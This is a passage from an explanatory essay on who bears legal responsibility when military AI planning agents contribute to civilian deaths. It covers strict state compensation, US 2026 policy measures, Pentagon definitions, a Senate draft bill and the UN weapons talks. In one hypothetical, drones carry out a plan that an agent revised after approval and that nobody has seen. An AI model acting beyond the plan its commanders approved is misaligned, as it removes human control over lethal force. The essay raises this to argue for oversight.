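Crootof would move the burden from the individual to the state. Her proposal, first published in 2016, is based on tort law, the part of the law that makes people pay for harm they cause. Even when no one has acted intentionally or recklessly, an autonomous weapon can do something that would be a serious violation of IHL if a soldier did it on purpose. Crootof calls this a "war tort" and would make the state that used the weapon pay for it without proof of fault. Such strict liability has precedents. Under a 1972 treaty, for example, a country that launches a satellite pays for damage the satellite causes on the ground, however careful the launch was.

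Compensation does not require blame because it is not a punishment, so this approach avoids the objection that defeats most criminal proposals. The families at the river would receive money even if the commander had called the engineer and the engineer had been wrong.

It would also give ministries a reason to fix faults that no single commander can see. Suppose one attack in every hundred on a utility kills 39 more people than the agent predicted, and the state pays a million dollars for each death. These extra deaths would cost the state an average of 390,000 dollars per attack. A ministry that could prevent them for 50,000 dollars an attack, by tracing what each utility supplies, would save money.

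The weakness of compensation is that a rich state can pay and carry on as before. Nobody stands trial, and relatives may feel that the army has paid to avoid punishment. This is a reason to keep criminal law for the guilty, and Crootof does not propose to replace it. A more practical objection is that states would have to agree to pay. Most governments have refused to let foreign civilians sue them over wars, and the states most likely to use military AI would owe the most.

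It is fairly clear when an autonomous weapon has carried out an attack, but it will be less clear when an agent has designed a plan, because nearly every plan will soon involve some AI. If the state owed strict compensation only where software had designed the plan, lawyers would argue over whether the agent designed option C or only helped the staff with it. It would also be hard to explain to a family why they get nothing when a captain, rather than an agent, overlooked the hospital. Crootof's later version (2022) avoids this by making states pay for civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. That rule is fairer but much more expensive, so it is harder to get states to accept.

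### American rules in 2026

None of these proposals has become law. The American measures of 2026 mostly deal with the design and use of AI systems, and only partly with who is responsible for the results.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the June memorandum that ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Its "Accountability" clause keeps commanders and heads of agencies responsible at every level of command, but for ensuring that AI is not used to censor speech, embed ideological bias or spy on people unlawfully, and that its use respects Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the clause the same way in its summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The townspeople at the river are not Americans and their complaint is not about privacy, so the clause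 does not address it.

The memorandum refers several times to the chain of command, but it creates no offence and no duty to investigate civilian deaths. It also states that it gives nobody a right enforceable in court. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests that the memorandum does more, saying that it preserves "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command".

Two other parts of the memorandum matter more for a planning agent. The first requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable and to operate in accordance with applicable law, which covers planning software as well as weapons. Controllability here means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. The second requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge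 and approval. This could affect who is to blame. If the developer discovered that its agent overlooked indirect deaths and offered a correction, but officials took two months to approve it, the state would struggle to blame the developer for an attack in the meantime.

The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version by early December.

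The existing directive requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to comply with the law of war, but its definitions fit planning agents poorly. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026), it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. At the river, the commander approved the target, so on a natural reading the agent is not an autonomous weapon.

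Tan also describes a case in which approval comes too early. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. If the swarm then breaks the law, it is also unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility. A planning agent that revises its tasks after approval would create the same problem. For example, a commander could approve a plan to destroy a substation, and two hours later the drones could be carrying out a revised plan that nobody has seen.

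In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. They propose a wider definition of an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including one that exists only as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would plainly cover an agent that sends armed drones to the substation by itself, but probably not one that only proposes options, since a person still has to act on them. However, Bondar and Mande add that the directive would then apply to any military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction. Proposing option C led to both, so this broader wording would include even an agent that only proposes options.

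The two wordings need to be reconciled before anyone puts them into a directive. The broad one could cover weather software, whose forecasts also lead to strikes, while the narrow one leaves out the planner that misled the commander. Classing planning software as a weapon would usefully bring it under the Pentagon's testing and review procedures, but it would not by itself make anyone liable for what the software recommends. Bondar and Mande mainly want American forces to adopt autonomy faster, and they consider indefinite caution a risk in itself.

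Congress may settle some of this by statute. The most relevant text is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June. According to Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the draft would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

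The phrase about ultimate responsibility is the least useful part because it does not specify an offence or a penalty. The records would help much more because they could show whether the commander saw the hospital's name. A prosecutor needs that evidence for a direct charge, and a careful commander needs it for a defence. The store of incidents could help put commanders in other brigades on notice. The same draft would require a Pentagon office to carry out realistic operational testing, but the department has cut that office's proposed budget by two-thirds.

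The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might apply to a planning agent, although its requirements on manual control and the choice of targets were written with weapons in mind. It is far from certain to become law in this form. The House passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

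The Pentagon is planning a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that it is meant to fix a purchasing system that has not kept up with technology. Vincent (2026) gives the latest timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, based on a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The department plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial capability by 1 October. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law passes in time.

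The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly, and it does not mention accountability. The command could still be useful, because it would gather in one place the kind of experts Margulies thinks should supervise autonomous systems. It would need responsibility for planning software as well as drones, and the power to withdraw a faulty agent from every unit at once, to help the river brigade.

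### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International rules are further away. When the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference in November 2026, many hoped to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported talks on a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty.

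The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. According to Løvold, at about two in the morning on the last night the text still proposed negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

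The 128 parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The instrument may or may not be binding. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced military AI might not take part.

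Even a strong treaty might not have covered the river case, since the talks are about weapons that select and attack targets. Some campaigners want broader coverage. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, includes AI in the targeting cycle among the technologies that endanger civilians. But governments cannot agree to negotiate even about weapons, so they seem unlikely to include planning software soon.

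| Measure | Agent that only proposes option C | Agent that also sends the drones |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11, accountability clause | Covered, but only for civil liberties and privacy | The same |
| NSPM-11, reliability and control | Covered | Covered |
| Directive 3000.09, existing definitions | Probably not covered | Covered if it chooses the target itself |
| Senate committee's draft bill | Possibly covered | Covered |
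| CSIS definition | Covered only on the broad wording | Covered |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not in its stated mission | Its drones probably are |
| UN instrument | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

Most of these measures apply to autonomous weapons, so whether they cover the attack on the substation depends on how the brigade destroys it. If soldiers lay the explosives by hand, no autonomous weapon is involved, even though the agent has made the same mistake and the same 40 people die. Congress could close this gap by applying the Senate's record-keeping rule to any estimate of civilian harm that an AI agent gives a commander approving an attack. The record for option C would show that the estimate of one death counted only the people at the site, and that nobody had asked who used the electricity.
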